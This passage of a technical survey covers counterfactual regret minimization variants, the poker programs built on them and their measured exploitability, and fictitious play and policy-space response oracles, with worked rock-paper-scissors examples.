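| CFR | Plain sum | Equal |
| CFR+ | Negative totals reset to zero | t |
| Linear CFR | New regrets multiplied by t | t |
| Discounted CFR | Positive totals multiplied by t^1.5/(t^1.5 + 1), negative totals halved | t² |

Discounted CFR, with the settings in the last row, outperformed CFR+ in every game that Brown and Sandholm tested. In both algorithms, negative totals never become very large, so an implementation cannot easily identify hopeless actions and skip them. In some games, skipping these actions saves more than 90% of the computation.

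CFR+ also updates the players in turns instead of simultaneously. In *Why Alternation Speeds Up Counterfactual Regret Minimization?*, Li and Huang (2026) report a benefit of one to two orders of magnitude and call it largely unexplained. A common explanation is that seeing the opponent's new policy works like predicting it. Li and Huang tested this on a family of games with two actions per player by comparing two algorithms that receive the same new information. One adds the information to its stored regrets, while the other uses it for one prediction and discards it. The algorithm that discards it ended with 5 to 154 times the exploitability of the other, which is strong evidence against the simplest form of that explanation.

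### Sampling

Monte Carlo CFR visits only a sample of the game's states in each iteration, whereas the versions described so far visit all of them. External sampling tries every action for the player whose regrets it is updating, but only one sampled action for the opponent and for chance. Outcome sampling follows a single playthrough. Zinkevich and colleagues sampled only the cards in their hold'em experiment. After 200 million iterations, the algorithm had visited each state fewer than 2.5 times on average, yet exploitability within the simplified game was below 13 thousandths of a big blind.

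Outcome sampling visits some states more often than others, and corrects for this by dividing each result by the probability of having sampled it. This correction is called importance weighting. If sampling reaches a decision once in a thousand games, that visit counts a thousand times. The estimates are right on average but have very high variance, which increases as games get longer.

External sampling gives regret estimates that vary much less than those from outcome sampling, but it needs a simulator that can return to the same situation and try another action. An agent that learns only by playing games from start to finish has to use outcome sampling.

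### Neural versions

Even with sampling, CFR keeps a table of separate totals for every information state and learns nothing about states it has not visited. Deep CFR, from *Deep Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (2018), replaces the table with a neural network. It collects regrets by external sampling, stores them in a large buffer and trains the network to predict the average regret of each action, including in states it has not visited. Regret matching on these predictions gives the next policy.

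*DREAM* (Steinberger, Lerer and Brown, 2020) adapted this to outcome sampling. It trains a second network to predict how much each action will win. The sampled result only corrects the prediction for the action taken, so an accurate prediction leaves little error for the importance weight to magnify. However, DREAM still needs a weight for the probability of reaching the state.

ESCHER, from McAleer, Farina and colleagues (2022), avoids importance weights. The player whose regrets are being updated explores with a fixed policy, such as choosing uniformly among the legal actions, while the opponent follows its current policy. The algorithm estimates regrets from a network's predictions instead of the game's final result. This scales all the regrets in a state by the same factor, which depends only on how often the fixed policy reaches that state. Regret matching uses only the proportions between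 the regrets of actions in the same state, so the scaling does not change the policy it produces.

In phantom tic-tac-toe, where players cannot see each other's moves, the variance of the estimated regrets was 0.26 for ESCHER and 46 million for DREAM. Part of this gap is a difference in scale, since ESCHER never multiplies the regrets of rarely reached states. That difference still matters because neural networks are hard to train on targets that differ by many orders of magnitude.

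ESCHER's weakness is that uniform exploration covers large games poorly. If a player makes ten decisions with ten options each, uniform exploration tries any particular sequence of those choices about once in ten billion games, and most of the positions it reaches follow from senseless moves. The constant in ESCHER's regret bound is inversely proportional to the probability of reaching the least-visited state. McAleer and colleagues acknowledge that uniform sampling can be far from optimal. In theory, the best sampling policy reaches every ending equally often, but finding such a policy for a large game is an open problem.

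Neural methods have also been slow to benefit from discounting or resetting past regrets. A buffer of past regrets is enough to estimate their sum, or a weighted sum as in linear CFR, but not to reset negative totals, because each new total depends on the previous one after its reset. In *Deep (Predictive) Discounted Counterfactual Regret Minimization*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) solve this by training each iteration's network on the previous network's output, reset and discounted, plus the newly sampled regrets. They found that this converged faster than earlier neural methods that learn without a simulator. However, one network's errors may carry over into the next.

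### Only the average converges

In CFR, only the average policy across iterations converges to equilibrium. Neller and Lanctot call the belief that the final policy does so the most common misunderstanding of the algorithm. Tabular CFR can easily track the average by keeping a second running total. This is harder with neural networks. Deep CFR trains a separate network to imitate the average of all past policies, which adds another source of error. The training data must also represent every iteration, so the buffer has to keep growing or discard some of the data.

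One option is to store the networks instead of averaging them. Single Deep CFR, a later version that Steinberger and colleagues also follow, saves the regret network from every iteration, picks one at random before each game and uses it until the game ends. This plays the policy π̄ from the equilibrium proof, so it introduces no further approximation. It takes disk space, and computing the actual probabilities, for example to measure exploitability, requires evaluating every stored network. This seems satisfactory for an agent that only has to play.

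Another reply is that the final policy is often good in practice. Tammelin and colleagues found that CFR+'s current policy converged faster than CFR's average policy in a small poker game, and they used the current policy for their solution of limit hold'em. But Li and Huang cite work showing that the current policies of CFR+'s update rule can cycle while their average converges. Smoothed or perturbed versions of the rule restore a convergence guarantee for the last iterate, as regularized self-play does.

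### Update rules from a language-model search

There are many possible formulas for discounting and averaging, and researchers have mostly chosen among them by trial and error. *Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models* describes an automated search in which AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, had the language model Gemini 2.5 Pro repeatedly rewrite the code that accumulates regrets, turns them into a policy and averages the policies. AlphaEvolve was more likely to build on versions that reached lower exploitability on four small training games.

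The resulting algorithm, VAD-CFR, had the lowest exploitability on 15 of 18 games after 1,000 iterations, against seven human-designed versions. It was also needlessly complicated. Removing the component that tracks how volatile the regrets are, from which the algorithm takes its name, barely affected results on new games. The researchers kept just three features in a simpler version, WOP-CFR:

- It leaves the first 500 iterations out of the average policy.
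- It multiplies negative totals by t^−0.1/(t^−0.1 + 1) in each iteration.
- It adds a prediction of the next regret, equal to a shrinking fraction of the latest one, and raises the result to the power 1.5 before computing probabilities.

The simpler version's exploitability was about six times as high on the training games but about 24% lower on the others, averaged over the middle half of games in each set. Much of the extra complexity was therefore overfitting. Some of what remains is also less novel than it looks. The discount factor for negative totals, which the paper calls extreme, falls only from a half in the first iteration to a third in the thousandth, compared with a constant half in discounted CFR. The 500-iteration delay is half the length of the 1,000-iteration test, so the best delay for longer runs may be different.

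In the same search, AlphaEvolve also rewrote part of policy-space response oracles (PSRO), which repeatedly adds to a population a best response to a mixture of its policies. AlphaEvolve changed the code that chooses the mixture. The simplified result, PM-PSRO, uses regret matching, except that it compares each policy's payoff with the plain average over the population instead of the current mixture's payoff. It ranked in the top three on all 18 games, although these tests used exact best responses, which are unavailable in large games. A follow-up paper, *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (Li, Schultz and colleagues, 2026), used language models to develop search methods meant to work across many games.

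The new CFR and PSRO rules come from a single run of the search and have no proof of convergence. Several of the test games have three or four players, where low exploitability guarantees less. All the test games have fewer than 350,000 information states, and the comparison did not include neural methods, so it is unclear whether the new rules would help in games too large to store in a table.

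## Poker programs built on regret minimization

Researchers have developed regret minimization furthest in poker, where they have also best measured the exploitability that remains. They report it in thousandths of a big blind per game (mbb/g). Always folding loses 750 mbb/g, the average of the two forced bets, so a program with higher exploitability would do better against its worst-case opponent by folding every hand.

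### Limit hold'em, essentially solved

In January 2015, the creators of the program Cepheus announced that they had "essentially solved" two-player limit hold'em. *Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved* (Bowling, Burch and colleagues, 2017), an extended version of the announcement, reports that a best response to Cepheus wins only 0.986 milli-big-blinds per game (mbb/g).

The game has 3.19 × 10¹⁴ information states, or 1.38 × 10¹³ if equivalent ones are counted once. Storing the regrets and the policy would normally take 262 terabytes, but the team compressed them to under 11. They ran CFR+, the version of counterfactual regret minimization that resets negative regrets, on 4,800 processor cores for 68.5 days, completing 1,579 passes through the whole game. They also computed the average policy but discarded it because it was more exploitable than the final one.

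The word "essentially" has a precise meaning here. Imagine someone who plays a perfect best response to Cepheus, 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day, every day for 70 years. That is about 61 million hands. The result of a single hand has a standard deviation of about 5 big blinds, so the average over a lifetime has a standard deviation of

5 / √61,000,000 ≈ 0.00064 big blinds, or 0.64 mbb/g

After a lifetime of play, a player would have to be ahead by 1.64 standard deviations, or about 1 mbb/g, to be 95% confident that Cepheus is beatable. Cepheus's exploitability is just below this threshold, so even a worst-case opponent who played perfectly for a lifetime would have at least a 1-in-20 chance of being behind.

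The calculation also shows that the dealer's seat is worth between 87.7 and 89.7 mbb/g. This range is about twice as wide as the exploitability, which follows from how exploitability is defined.

Bowling and colleagues then had Cepheus play older programs whose exploitability was already known. All the figures are in mbb/g.

| Program | Exploitability | Average loss to Cepheus |
|---|---|---|
| Polaris 2008 | 235 | 22 |
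| Hyperborean 2009 | 441 | 19 |
| Hyperborean 2010 | 135 | 11 |
| Hyperborean 2011 | 106 | 8 |
| CFR-BR 2012 | 37 | 9 |

Polaris narrowly beat a team of professionals in 2008 despite an exploitability of 235. The designers of Hyperborean 2009 solved the game in separate fragments, which allowed more detail but gave no guarantee for the game as a whole. Hyperborean was almost twice as exploitable as Polaris but lost slightly less to Cepheus. Even a nearly perfect opponent such as Cepheus is a poor test of exploitability, because an equilibrium policy is not designed to exploit weaknesses.

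Cepheus won more from people. Bowling and colleagues ranked visitors to its website by half of each person's games and measured their losses on the other half, so that lucky players would not be mistaken for skilled ones. The top fifth of players still lost 87 milli-big-blinds per game.

### Abstraction in no-limit hold'em

No-limit hold'em has far too many decision points for any computer to store a policy for each one. For years, the strongest programs instead used an abstraction, a smaller game that resembles the real one. Their designers solved the abstraction with CFR and translated its policy back to the full game.

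Card abstraction groups similar hands so that the program plays every hand in a group the same way. In *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker*, Brown and Sandholm describe sorting the 2.4 billion possible hands in the last betting round into 1.25 million groups. A king-high flush might share a group with a queen-high flush. The program would then call a huge bet equally often with either, and an opponent who can tell the two hands apart would profit.

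Bet abstraction keeps only a few bet sizes, usually fractions of the pot. If an opponent bets some other amount, the program rounds it to one of those sizes. Suppose the pot holds 100 chips in the last round and the opponent bluffs with a bet of 150. A program whose abstraction includes only bets of 100 and 200 might round up to 200 and call a third of the time. This would be right against a real bet of 200, since a bluff would break even, winning 100 chips two-thirds of the time and losing 200 the rest of the time. But against a bet of 150, the same response gives the bluffer an average profit of about 17 chips, whatever cards they hold.

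CFR's guarantee covers only the abstract game, so a program can be very close to equilibrium there and still be badly exploitable in the full game. *DeepStack* (Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues, 2017) reports that Claudico, an abstraction-based program, lost to a team of professionals by 91 mbb/g in 2015.

### The local best response test

The problem was worse than that loss showed. In *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, Lisý and Bowling (2016) built a simple attacker called local best response. It has access to the program's full policy, so after each of the program's actions it can use Bayes' rule to calculate the exact probability that the program holds each possible hand.

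The attacker then looks one action ahead. It assumes that if the program doesn't fold immediately, neither player will bet again. The value of raising by a chips is then

f × P + (1 − f) × [w × (P + a) − (1 − w) × (c + a)]

Here P is the current pot, c is the cost of calling, f is the probability that the program folds, and w is the attacker's chance of having the better hand if the program doesn't fold. The attacker compares this value with the values of calling and folding, then takes the best option.

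Lisý and Bowling tested four entrants from the Annual Computer Poker Competition, including the second- and third-placed programs from 2016. They also tested "Full Cards", a program that distinguishes every hand but uses only four actions: fold, call, bet the pot and bet everything. Each figure in the table is the attacker's average winnings in mbb/g over 100,000 hands, with a margin of error of at most about 160.

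| Program | Attacker may only fold or call | Attacker's best result |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean 2013 | 1,048 | 5,062 |
| Hyperborean 2014 | 721 | 4,789 |
| Slumbot 2016 | 522 | 4,020 |
| Act1 2016 | 407 | 3,302 |
| Full Cards | −424 | 2,403 |

Each of the four competition programs lost more than four times as much to the attacker as it would have lost by folding every hand. In their 2016 matches against each other, the top three programs were separated by less than 24 mbb/g. Slumbot beat Act1 in the competition but lost more to the attacker than Act1 did.

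Card abstraction caused most of the competition programs' losses to the attacker. The attacker won 4,789 from Hyperborean 2014 using only bet sizes already included in the program's version of the game, so rounding played no part. But removing card abstraction makes the game so large that very few bet sizes fit in memory. Full Cards took almost two terabytes even with half the usual number of chips, and the attacker beat it easily by betting amounts that its version of the game left out.

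As with any approximate best response, the attacker's winnings are only a lower bound on exploitability, and the bound can be very loose. When both sides used only Full Cards' four actions, a true best response won 90 mbb/g from Full Cards, while local best response lost 536. Local best response is also greedy. With 56 bet sizes available from the start, it won only 574 mbb/g from Hyperborean 2014, but it won 4,675 when it had to check or call in the first two rounds, because waiting let the pot grow and revealed more about the program's hand.

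A later attacker, from *Continual Depth-limited Responses for Computing Counter-strategies in Sequential Games* (2021), won significantly more from Slumbot than local best response did. These programs may therefore be considerably more exploitable than we would conclude from the table.

### Why search is harder with hidden cards

A program can avoid coarse abstractions by computing a detailed policy only for the situation it is in. Chess programs do this by searching a few moves ahead and estimating the value of the resulting positions. In *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker*, Brown and Sandholm use rock-paper-scissors to show that the same method fails when information is hidden.

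Suppose player 1 in rock-paper-scissors moves first but keeps the move secret. A search that looks one move ahead needs a value for "player 1 chose rock". If it assumes that player 2 will reply with the equilibrium policy, all three moves are worth 0, so the search may settle on always playing rock. But the value of rock depends on how often player 1 chooses it, and if player 1 always does, player 2 can switch to paper and win every time.

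The same problem arises when a poker program solves a subgame, which is everything that can follow from the current public cards and betting. The simplest method estimates the opponent's hand by assuming that the opponent has followed the program's precomputed policy up to that point. This method is called unsafe subgame solving because the opponent may have played differently.

Safe subgame solving gives the simulated opponent an extra choice at the start of the subgame. The solver deals the opponent a random hand and offers a fixed payoff equal to that hand's value under the old policy. The opponent can take this payoff or play on against the new policy. If the new policy is weak against certain hands, the opponent will play on with those hands, which forces the solver to fix the weakness.

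Brown and Sandholm compared both methods in simplified versions of hold'em, where they could calculate exploitability exactly (in mbb/g):

| Game | No subgame solving | Unsafe | Safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small two-round hold'em | 91.3 | 5.5 | 22.6 |
| Large two-round hold'em | 41.3 | 397 | 9.8 |
| Three-round hold'em | 346 | 79.3 | 72.6 |

The unsafe method did best in one game but made the policy almost ten times as exploitable in another. The safe method cut exploitability by a factor of at least four in all three games.

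### DeepStack

DeepStack uses a method called continual re-solving. At every decision, it solves the current subgame, uses the solution to choose one action and then discards it, so it never stores a complete policy. Between decisions, it keeps only the probability that it would hold each hand given its play so far, and a value for each hand the opponent might hold. The next safe solve uses these values as the fixed payoffs.

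When DeepStack acts, it updates both lists from the policy it has just computed. When a new public card appears, it removes the hands that card makes impossible and looks up the opponent's values for that card. When the opponent acts, it leaves both lists unchanged, so it never has to round the opponent's bet to a known size.

Solving to the end of the game would take too long early in a hand, so DeepStack usually stops at the end of the betting round and uses a neural network to estimate what every hand is worth to each player. The network's inputs are the pot, the public cards and the probabilities of both players' hands. Including the probabilities avoids the rock-paper-scissors problem. The training data came from solving 10 million random situations after the fourth public card and one million after the third.

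Moravčík and colleagues prove that if the network's error is below ε and each solve uses T iterations of CFR, exploitability is less than

k₁ε + k₂/√T

where k₁ and k₂ are constants that depend on the game. However, the proof requires the solver to consider every legal bet. To act within about five seconds on one graphics card, DeepStack considers only a few, so the guarantee doesn't apply to the program that actually played.

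In late 2016, DeepStack played 44,852 hands against 33 professionals. It won 486 mbb/g after a statistical correction for luck, with a margin of error of 40. Eleven players completed the full 3,000 hands, and ten of them lost by a statistically significant margin. The best of the eleven lost an estimated 70 mbb/g, with a margin of error of 119. Brown and Sandholm object that the professionals did not specialize in two-player no-limit poker, and that no one had shown that DeepStack could beat earlier programs head to head.

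Local best response found no weakness in DeepStack, losing between 383 and 775 mbb/g depending on the bets it could use. It lost even in tests with 56 bet sizes like those that had revealed Full Cards' weakness. This is good evidence that DeepStack lacks the obvious weaknesses of its predecessors. But local best response has also lost 536 mbb/g to a program with a known weakness, so its losses to DeepStack don't show that DeepStack's exploitability is low.

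### Libratus

Libratus combines a precomputed policy, called a blueprint, with safe subgame solving. It usually follows the blueprint in the first two betting rounds, where the abstraction distinguishes every hand and includes many bet sizes. From the third round on, it solves the rest of the hand in real time without grouping any cards.

If the opponent makes a bet that is not in Libratus's abstraction, Libratus solves a new subgame that includes that exact bet. The fixed payoff for each opposing hand is the most that hand could have earned from a bet already in the abstraction, so the unusual bet should gain the opponent nothing. Libratus repeats this for each such bet, which is why the method is called nested subgame solving. In a small poker game, rounding unfamiliar bets to ones in the abstraction left an exploitability of 1,465 mbb/g, and nested safe solving reduced it to 119 mbb/g.

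The guarantee depends on how accurately the blueprint estimates the opponent's values. Brown and Sandholm prove that if no estimate is off by more than Δ, the resulting policy's exploitability is at most 2Δ higher than that of the best policy that differs from the blueprint only in the subgames. Earlier methods used upper bounds on these values, which were safer but made the program too cautious. Libratus also solves one subgame unsafely when it first reaches the third round of a hand, because this often works well and needs less stored information.

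Rounding bet sizes remained a weakness in the first two betting rounds, so Libratus repaired its blueprint overnight. Each day of its match against professionals, it recorded the first-round bet sizes its opponents used most, giving priority to those far from any size in the blueprint. It then computed responses to about three of them each night. The new responses approximate equilibrium play instead of targeting these opponents' mistakes, so they should help against anyone.

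In January 2017, Libratus played 120,000 hands over 20 days against four specialists in two-player no-limit hold'em, who shared a $200,000 prize pool. It won 147 mbb/g overall and beat all four individually. The chance of a result this good from luck alone was about 1 in 5,000, if the hands are treated as independent. This is probably the strongest test of any poker program against humans, since experts had nearly three weeks and a financial incentive to find a weakness. The match doesn't show how much a best response would win against Libratus, and Brown and Sandholm calculated exact exploitability only for the smaller games.

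Brown and Sandholm say that removing actions a program rarely chooses generally helps against opponents that do not adapt, but makes the program more predictable and thus more exploitable. Their blueprint alone lost by 8 mbb/g to Baby Tartanian8, the winner of the 2016 computer competition. It won by 18 mbb/g after they removed these actions, although the change is within the margin of error. The full program did not remove them in the last two betting rounds and won by 63 mbb/g.

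### Pluribus and six-player poker

Pluribus extended this approach to six-player no-limit hold'em. Computing its blueprint took eight days on a single 64-core server, which would have cost about $144 to rent. During play, Pluribus searches to a limited depth, beyond which each player can choose among four strategies for the rest of the game: the blueprint and versions of it biased toward folding, calling or raising. An unbalanced policy, such as always playing rock in rock-paper-scissors, then scores badly because an opponent can switch to a strategy that exploits it. *Depth-Limited Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (2018) had introduced this method for two players.

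In one experiment, Pluribus played 10,000 hands against five professionals at a time, from a pool of 13. It won an average of 48 mbb/g, with a standard error of 25. In another, two professionals each played 5,000 hands against five copies of Pluribus, which won an average of 32 mbb/g, with a standard error of 15. Brown and Sandholm used one-tailed tests, which gave p-values of 0.028 and 0.014. A two-sided 95% interval for the first result runs from about −1 to 97 mbb/g, so the evidence that Pluribus is better than professionals is decent but much weaker than the evidence for Libratus.

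Neither result comes with an exploitability guarantee. With six players, low regret no longer implies that the average policies approach equilibrium. Even an equilibrium policy would not protect its player, as in the three-player voting game.

Brown and Sandholm interpret Pluribus's steady performance over the 12 days of the first experiment as a sign that the professionals found no exploitable weakness. The data are only weak evidence for this. If the hands were equally variable throughout, the difference in win rate between the first and second halves would have a standard error of about 50 mbb/g, so a substantial decline could easily go unnoticed.

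### ReBeL and later programs

ReBeL, introduced in *Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search for Imperfect-Information Games* (2020), learns from situations that arise when it plays itself, whereas DeepStack's network learned from randomly generated ones. ReBeL uses search during both training and play. It treats the probabilities of the players' hidden hands as part of the game's state, which gives each state a well-defined value. The paper proves that ReBeL converges to equilibrium in any two-player zero-sum game. In games without hidden information, ReBeL becomes similar to AlphaZero.

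*Student of Games* (2021) uses one algorithm for chess, Go, poker and the board game Scotland Yard. The algorithm provably approaches perfect play as computation and network capacity grow, and it beat the strongest openly available program for two-player no-limit hold'em. Such guarantees apply only in the limit, so they do not establish how exploitable a finished program is.

A program can beat public programs and still be highly exploitable. Slumbot, which won the 2018 computer competition, is a common benchmark because anyone can play it online. In *OpenHoldem* (2020), a DeepStack-like program and one trained by reinforcement learning both beat Slumbot by a large margin, but so did a program built from hand-written rules. Local best response had already won 4,020 mbb/g from the 2016 version of Slumbot, so beating Slumbot does not show that a new program is hard to exploit.

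Regret minimization remains competitive in recent comparisons. Yi and Yi (2025), in *Beyond Game Theory Optimal*, found that Monte Carlo CFR performed best in two-player no-limit hold'em and that CFR was strongest in most games with more players. Their goal, though, was to maximize profit, not to minimize exploitability. Exact measurements of exploitability still come from much smaller games. *AlphaExploitem* (2026), which trains a poker agent to take advantage of weak opponents, describes exploitability as exactly computable for Kuhn and Leduc poker.

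## Fictitious play and policy-space response oracles

Counterfactual regret minimization has to estimate a regret for every action at every decision, which is hard for neural networks in large games. Methods built on best responses only need a way to find a good response to a fixed policy or mixture of policies, and any reinforcement learning algorithm can do this. A suitable mixture of best responses need not be highly exploitable, even if each one is. Fictitious play averages over all the responses so far, while policy-space response oracles (PSRO) keeps them in a population and calculates how often to use each one.

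### Fictitious play

George Brown proposed fictitious play in 1949 as a way to compute equilibria and published it in 1951. In every round, each player makes a best response to the opponent's average play so far. The table shows fictitious play in rock-paper-scissors. Both players start with rock and keep their previous move if two moves tie for best, so their moves are always identical. Each triple lists rock, paper and scissors in that order.

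| Round | Move | Times played so far | What each move would have won in total | Next move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rock | 1, 0, 0 | 0, 1, −1 | Paper |
| 2 | Paper | 1, 1, 0 | −1, 1, 0 | Paper |
| 3 | Paper | 1, 2, 0 | −2, 1, 1 | Paper |
| 4 | Paper | 1, 3, 0 | −3, 1, 2 | Scissors |
| 5 | Scissors | 1, 3, 1 | −2, 0, 2 | Scissors |
| 10 | Scissors | 1, 3, 6 | 3, −5, 2 | Rock |

The exploitability of the average policy is the largest total divided by the number of rounds, so it is 1 after round 1, ½ after round 4 and 3/10 after round 10. The players never settle on a move, but play rock once, paper 3 times, scissors 6 times, rock 9 times, paper 12 times and so on in ever longer runs. Only their average policy approaches ⅓ for each move. When a run ends at round t, the exploitability of that average is roughly 0.8/√t, so reaching 0.01 takes nearly 7,000 rounds.

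Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that when both players use fictitious play in a finite two-player zero-sum game, their average payoffs converge to the value of the game. *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018) describes this result and Lloyd Shapley's 1964 discovery of a non-zero-sum variant of rock-paper-scissors in which fictitious play never converges. Robinson's guarantee also fails if only one player uses fictitious play. An opponent who can predict that player's next move can win every round of matching pennies, whereas regret matching keeps regret low against any opponent.

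Convergence can be extremely slow. Robinson's proof implies an error that shrinks at least as fast as t^(−1/(m+n−2)), where m and n are the players' numbers of actions. With ten actions each, halving this bound takes 2¹⁸, or about 260,000, times as many rounds. In 1959 Samuel Karlin conjectured that the true rate is always t^(−1/2), as in the table. Daskalakis and Pan's *A Counter-Example to Karlin's Strong Conjecture for Fictitious Play* (2014) refuted this for the case where ties may break in the least helpful way. Wang's *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play* (2025) showed that the conjecture fails however ties are broken, using a 10-by-10 game that has no ties after the first step and converges no faster than t^(−1/3). *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play* (2026) extends this to arbitrarily slow polynomial rates.

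These games are specially constructed, and the conjectured rate does hold for a family of generalized rock-paper-scissors games. The slow convergence comes partly from moving in discrete steps. A continuous-time version converges at a rate of 1/T, according to *Do Not Discretize, Optimize* (2026).

### Fictitious self-play and its neural version

In a game with several decisions, the average at each situation has to weight each past best response by its own probability of reaching that situation, as in CFR. Fictitious self-play, which Heinrich, Lanctot and Silver introduced in 2015, gets this weighting from data. The agent records whole games in which it follows its past best responses, then learns to imitate the recorded actions, so a policy that never reaches a situation contributes no examples there.

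Heinrich and Silver (2016), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Self-Play in Imperfect-Information Games*, built a neural version, neural fictitious self-play (NFSP). Each agent has two networks and two memories:

1. Before each game, the agent chooses its best-response network with probability 0.1 and its average-policy network otherwise. It follows that choice until the game ends.
2. It stores every action and its outcome in a memory of recent play. The best-response network learns from this memory to predict how much each action will earn.
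3. If it followed the best-response network, it also stores its actions in a second memory. The average-policy network learns to imitate these actions.
4. Once training ends, the average-policy network is the agent's policy.

The 0.1 in the first step means that opponents mostly face the average policy, which they are meant to respond to, while the agent still produces examples of its own best responses. It would never produce these if it always played its average policy. The second memory uses reservoir sampling, which replaces old entries at random so that the memory remains an even sample of the agent's whole history.

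In Leduc hold'em, NFSP reached an exploitability of 0.06, compared with more than 2 for random play. Training diverged when the second memory held only recent actions, and progress stalled when agents followed their best responses half the time. Deep Q-learning, a standard method that trains only the first network, remained highly exploitable, and so did the average of its policies over training.

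NFSP also learned limit hold'em without any card abstraction. It lost to the top three programs of the 2014 computer poker competition by 52, 17 and 14 thousandths of a big blind per hand. That is respectable for a program with no built-in poker knowledge, but head-to-head results are weak evidence of how exploitable a program is.

### Double oracle and PSRO

Fictitious play gives every past response equal weight, even the poor early ones. In rock-paper-scissors, it finds all three moves by round 5 but needs thousands of rounds to balance them. The double oracle algorithm, which McMahan, Gordon and Blum introduced in 2003, instead solves a restricted game in which each player's moves are the policies found so far.

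Double oracle requires exact payoffs and best responses. Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, relaxed both requirements to get PSRO:

1. **Payoff table.** Play many games between every pair of opposing policies and record the average results.
2. **Meta-strategy solver.** Use the table to calculate a mixture over each player's policies, called a meta-strategy.
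3. **Best-response oracle.** For each player, train a new policy against the opponent's mixture, drawing one opposing policy at random before each game.
4. **Expansion.** Add the new policies to the populations and return to step 1 to fill in the missing payoffs.
5. **Stopping rule.** Stop when the new policies gain no more than a chosen threshold over the current mixtures, or when the budget runs out.

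The oracle can be any procedure that produces a good response, including search, evolution or a language model that writes programs.

Here is the algorithm on rock-paper-scissors, with an equilibrium solver and exact best responses. Both players start with only rock.

| Population | Equilibrium of the restricted game | Best response and its winnings | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | Always rock | Paper, 1 | 1 |
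| Rock, paper | Always paper | Scissors, 1 | 1 |
| Rock, paper, scissors | ⅓ each | Any move, 0 | 0 |

In the second row, paper beats rock, so there is no reason to play rock in the restricted game. Adding scissors makes rock useful again. In the third row, no response wins on average, so the algorithm stops at the exact equilibrium.

### Choosing the mixture

The solver in step 2 is replaceable, and different choices turn PSRO into older algorithms:

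| Mixture the new policy trains against | Resulting algorithm |
|---|---|
| The opponent's current policy, which is still learning | Self-play |
| The opponent's most recent finished policy | Iterated best response |
| All finished policies equally | Fictitious play |
| An equilibrium of the restricted game | Double oracle |

Lanctot and colleagues measured how much self-play agents overfit to the opponent they trained with. In a game of laser tag, they trained several pairs of agents that differed only in their random seed and then swapped partners between pairs. The players' combined score fell by 34%, 63% and 72% on three maps. When the agents were trained with a parallel version of PSRO, it fell by 6%, 8% and 15%. Training against a population therefore produced more general policies, though the experiment didn't measure exploitability.

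Training against an equilibrium mixture can also cause overfitting. In the second row of the rock-paper-scissors run, the new policy trains only against paper, so it isn't penalized for losing to rock. Lanctot and colleagues therefore gave every policy in the population a minimum probability. *Policy Space Response Oracles* (Bighashdel, Wang and colleagues, 2024) surveys many later solvers with the same aim, including some that mix the equilibrium with uniform play and others that stop before reaching an exact equilibrium. Other researchers change the oracle by adding a bonus for responses that differ from existing ones.

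### What the guarantee requires

Double oracle always finds an equilibrium in a finite two-player zero-sum game because the number of pure policies is finite and each iteration either adds a new one or finds that neither player can gain by deviating. In the second case, the current mixtures are an equilibrium of the full game, even if the algorithm has not generated every policy.

The argument requires exact best responses. If every learned response instead earns within ε of the best possible and the algorithm stops when the responses gain at most δ, then neither player can gain more than δ + ε by deviating. But nobody knows ε for a neural network trained on a large game. According to Bighashdel and colleagues, a weaker condition is enough for convergence in the long run. The learner must have some chance of finding an improvement whenever one exists.

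Even that condition fails if the learner is stuck at a local optimum. Suppose that in the second row of the rock-paper-scissors run, the learner never tries scissors and settles for paper, which ties. The measured gain is zero, so PSRO stops and returns "always paper" as an equilibrium, although its exploitability is 1. This error is unlikely in such a small game, but the chess attacker that never won a game against later AlphaZero-style programs failed in much the same way. The survey calls a result that the available learner could not improve on a "resource-bounded Nash equilibrium", which seems the right description of PSRO's output in any large game.

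Errors in the best responses do less damage when they are less systematic. Heinrich and Silver added random noise to the best responses in exact fictitious play on Leduc hold'em. More noise gave worse results, but exploitability kept falling at every noise level they tried. However, averaging or repeating training runs doesn't remove a blind spot that recurs in every run.

### How many policies a mixture needs

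Finite convergence is of little use if it takes too long. Zhang and Sandholm (2024), in *Exponential Lower Bounds on the Double Oracle Algorithm in Zero-Sum Games*, begin with a game in which player 1 writes a string of k bits and player 2 tries to guess it. The equilibrium is to flip a coin for each bit. A single randomized policy can do this, but a mixture of pure policies needs all 2ᵏ strings, which is over a million for k = 20.

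This example exaggerates the problem, since double oracle gets reasonably close to equilibrium with far fewer strings. The main counterexample is therefore a game with a very simple equilibrium. Each player picks a number from 0 to n − 1. The player with the larger number wins 1 point, or 2 points if it is larger by exactly one. Always picking n − 1 is optimal. But if the largest number in either population is 5, the best response is never higher than 6, because picking any higher number gives up the chance to win 2 points. The largest number in the populations therefore rises by at most one per iteration.

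If the players write their numbers in binary, one bit at a time, a game with n = 2ᵏ needs only about k states to describe. With 20 bits and random starting numbers, double oracle takes about 350,000 iterations on average, even when best responses are exact and unique.

Zhang and Sandholm themselves say that tens or hundreds of iterations are typically enough in practice, even in games too large to enumerate. Their result for this number game also doesn't cover poker, where players remember everything they have seen and the possible sequences of play form a tree. For zero-sum games of that kind, their exponential bound assumes the worst starting policies and the worst choice whenever there are several equilibria or best responses. Other versions of double oracle avoid the problem by mixing at individual decisions, and they need a number of iterations at most polynomial in the size of the game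 tree.

The drawback of mixing whole policies also appears in ordinary experiments. In Leduc hold'em, Lanctot and colleagues found that PSRO's exploitability fell faster than NFSP's at first but then levelled off, and NFSP ended up less exploitable. They think this is because NFSP can learn accurate probabilities deep in the game, whereas PSRO only randomizes once, when it picks a policy at the start. However, PSRO won more against a fixed set of weaker opponents. In later benchmarks, well-tuned policy gradient methods did better than both.

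### Exploitability that rises during training

Researchers usually stop PSRO long before it converges, so the intermediate mixtures also need to be hard to exploit. In the rock-paper-scissors run, the first new policy didn't reduce exploitability at all. Adding a policy can even increase it. *Anytime PSRO for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (McAleer, Wang and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with three strategies. The second beats the first by 1, the third beats the second by 2, and the first and third tie.

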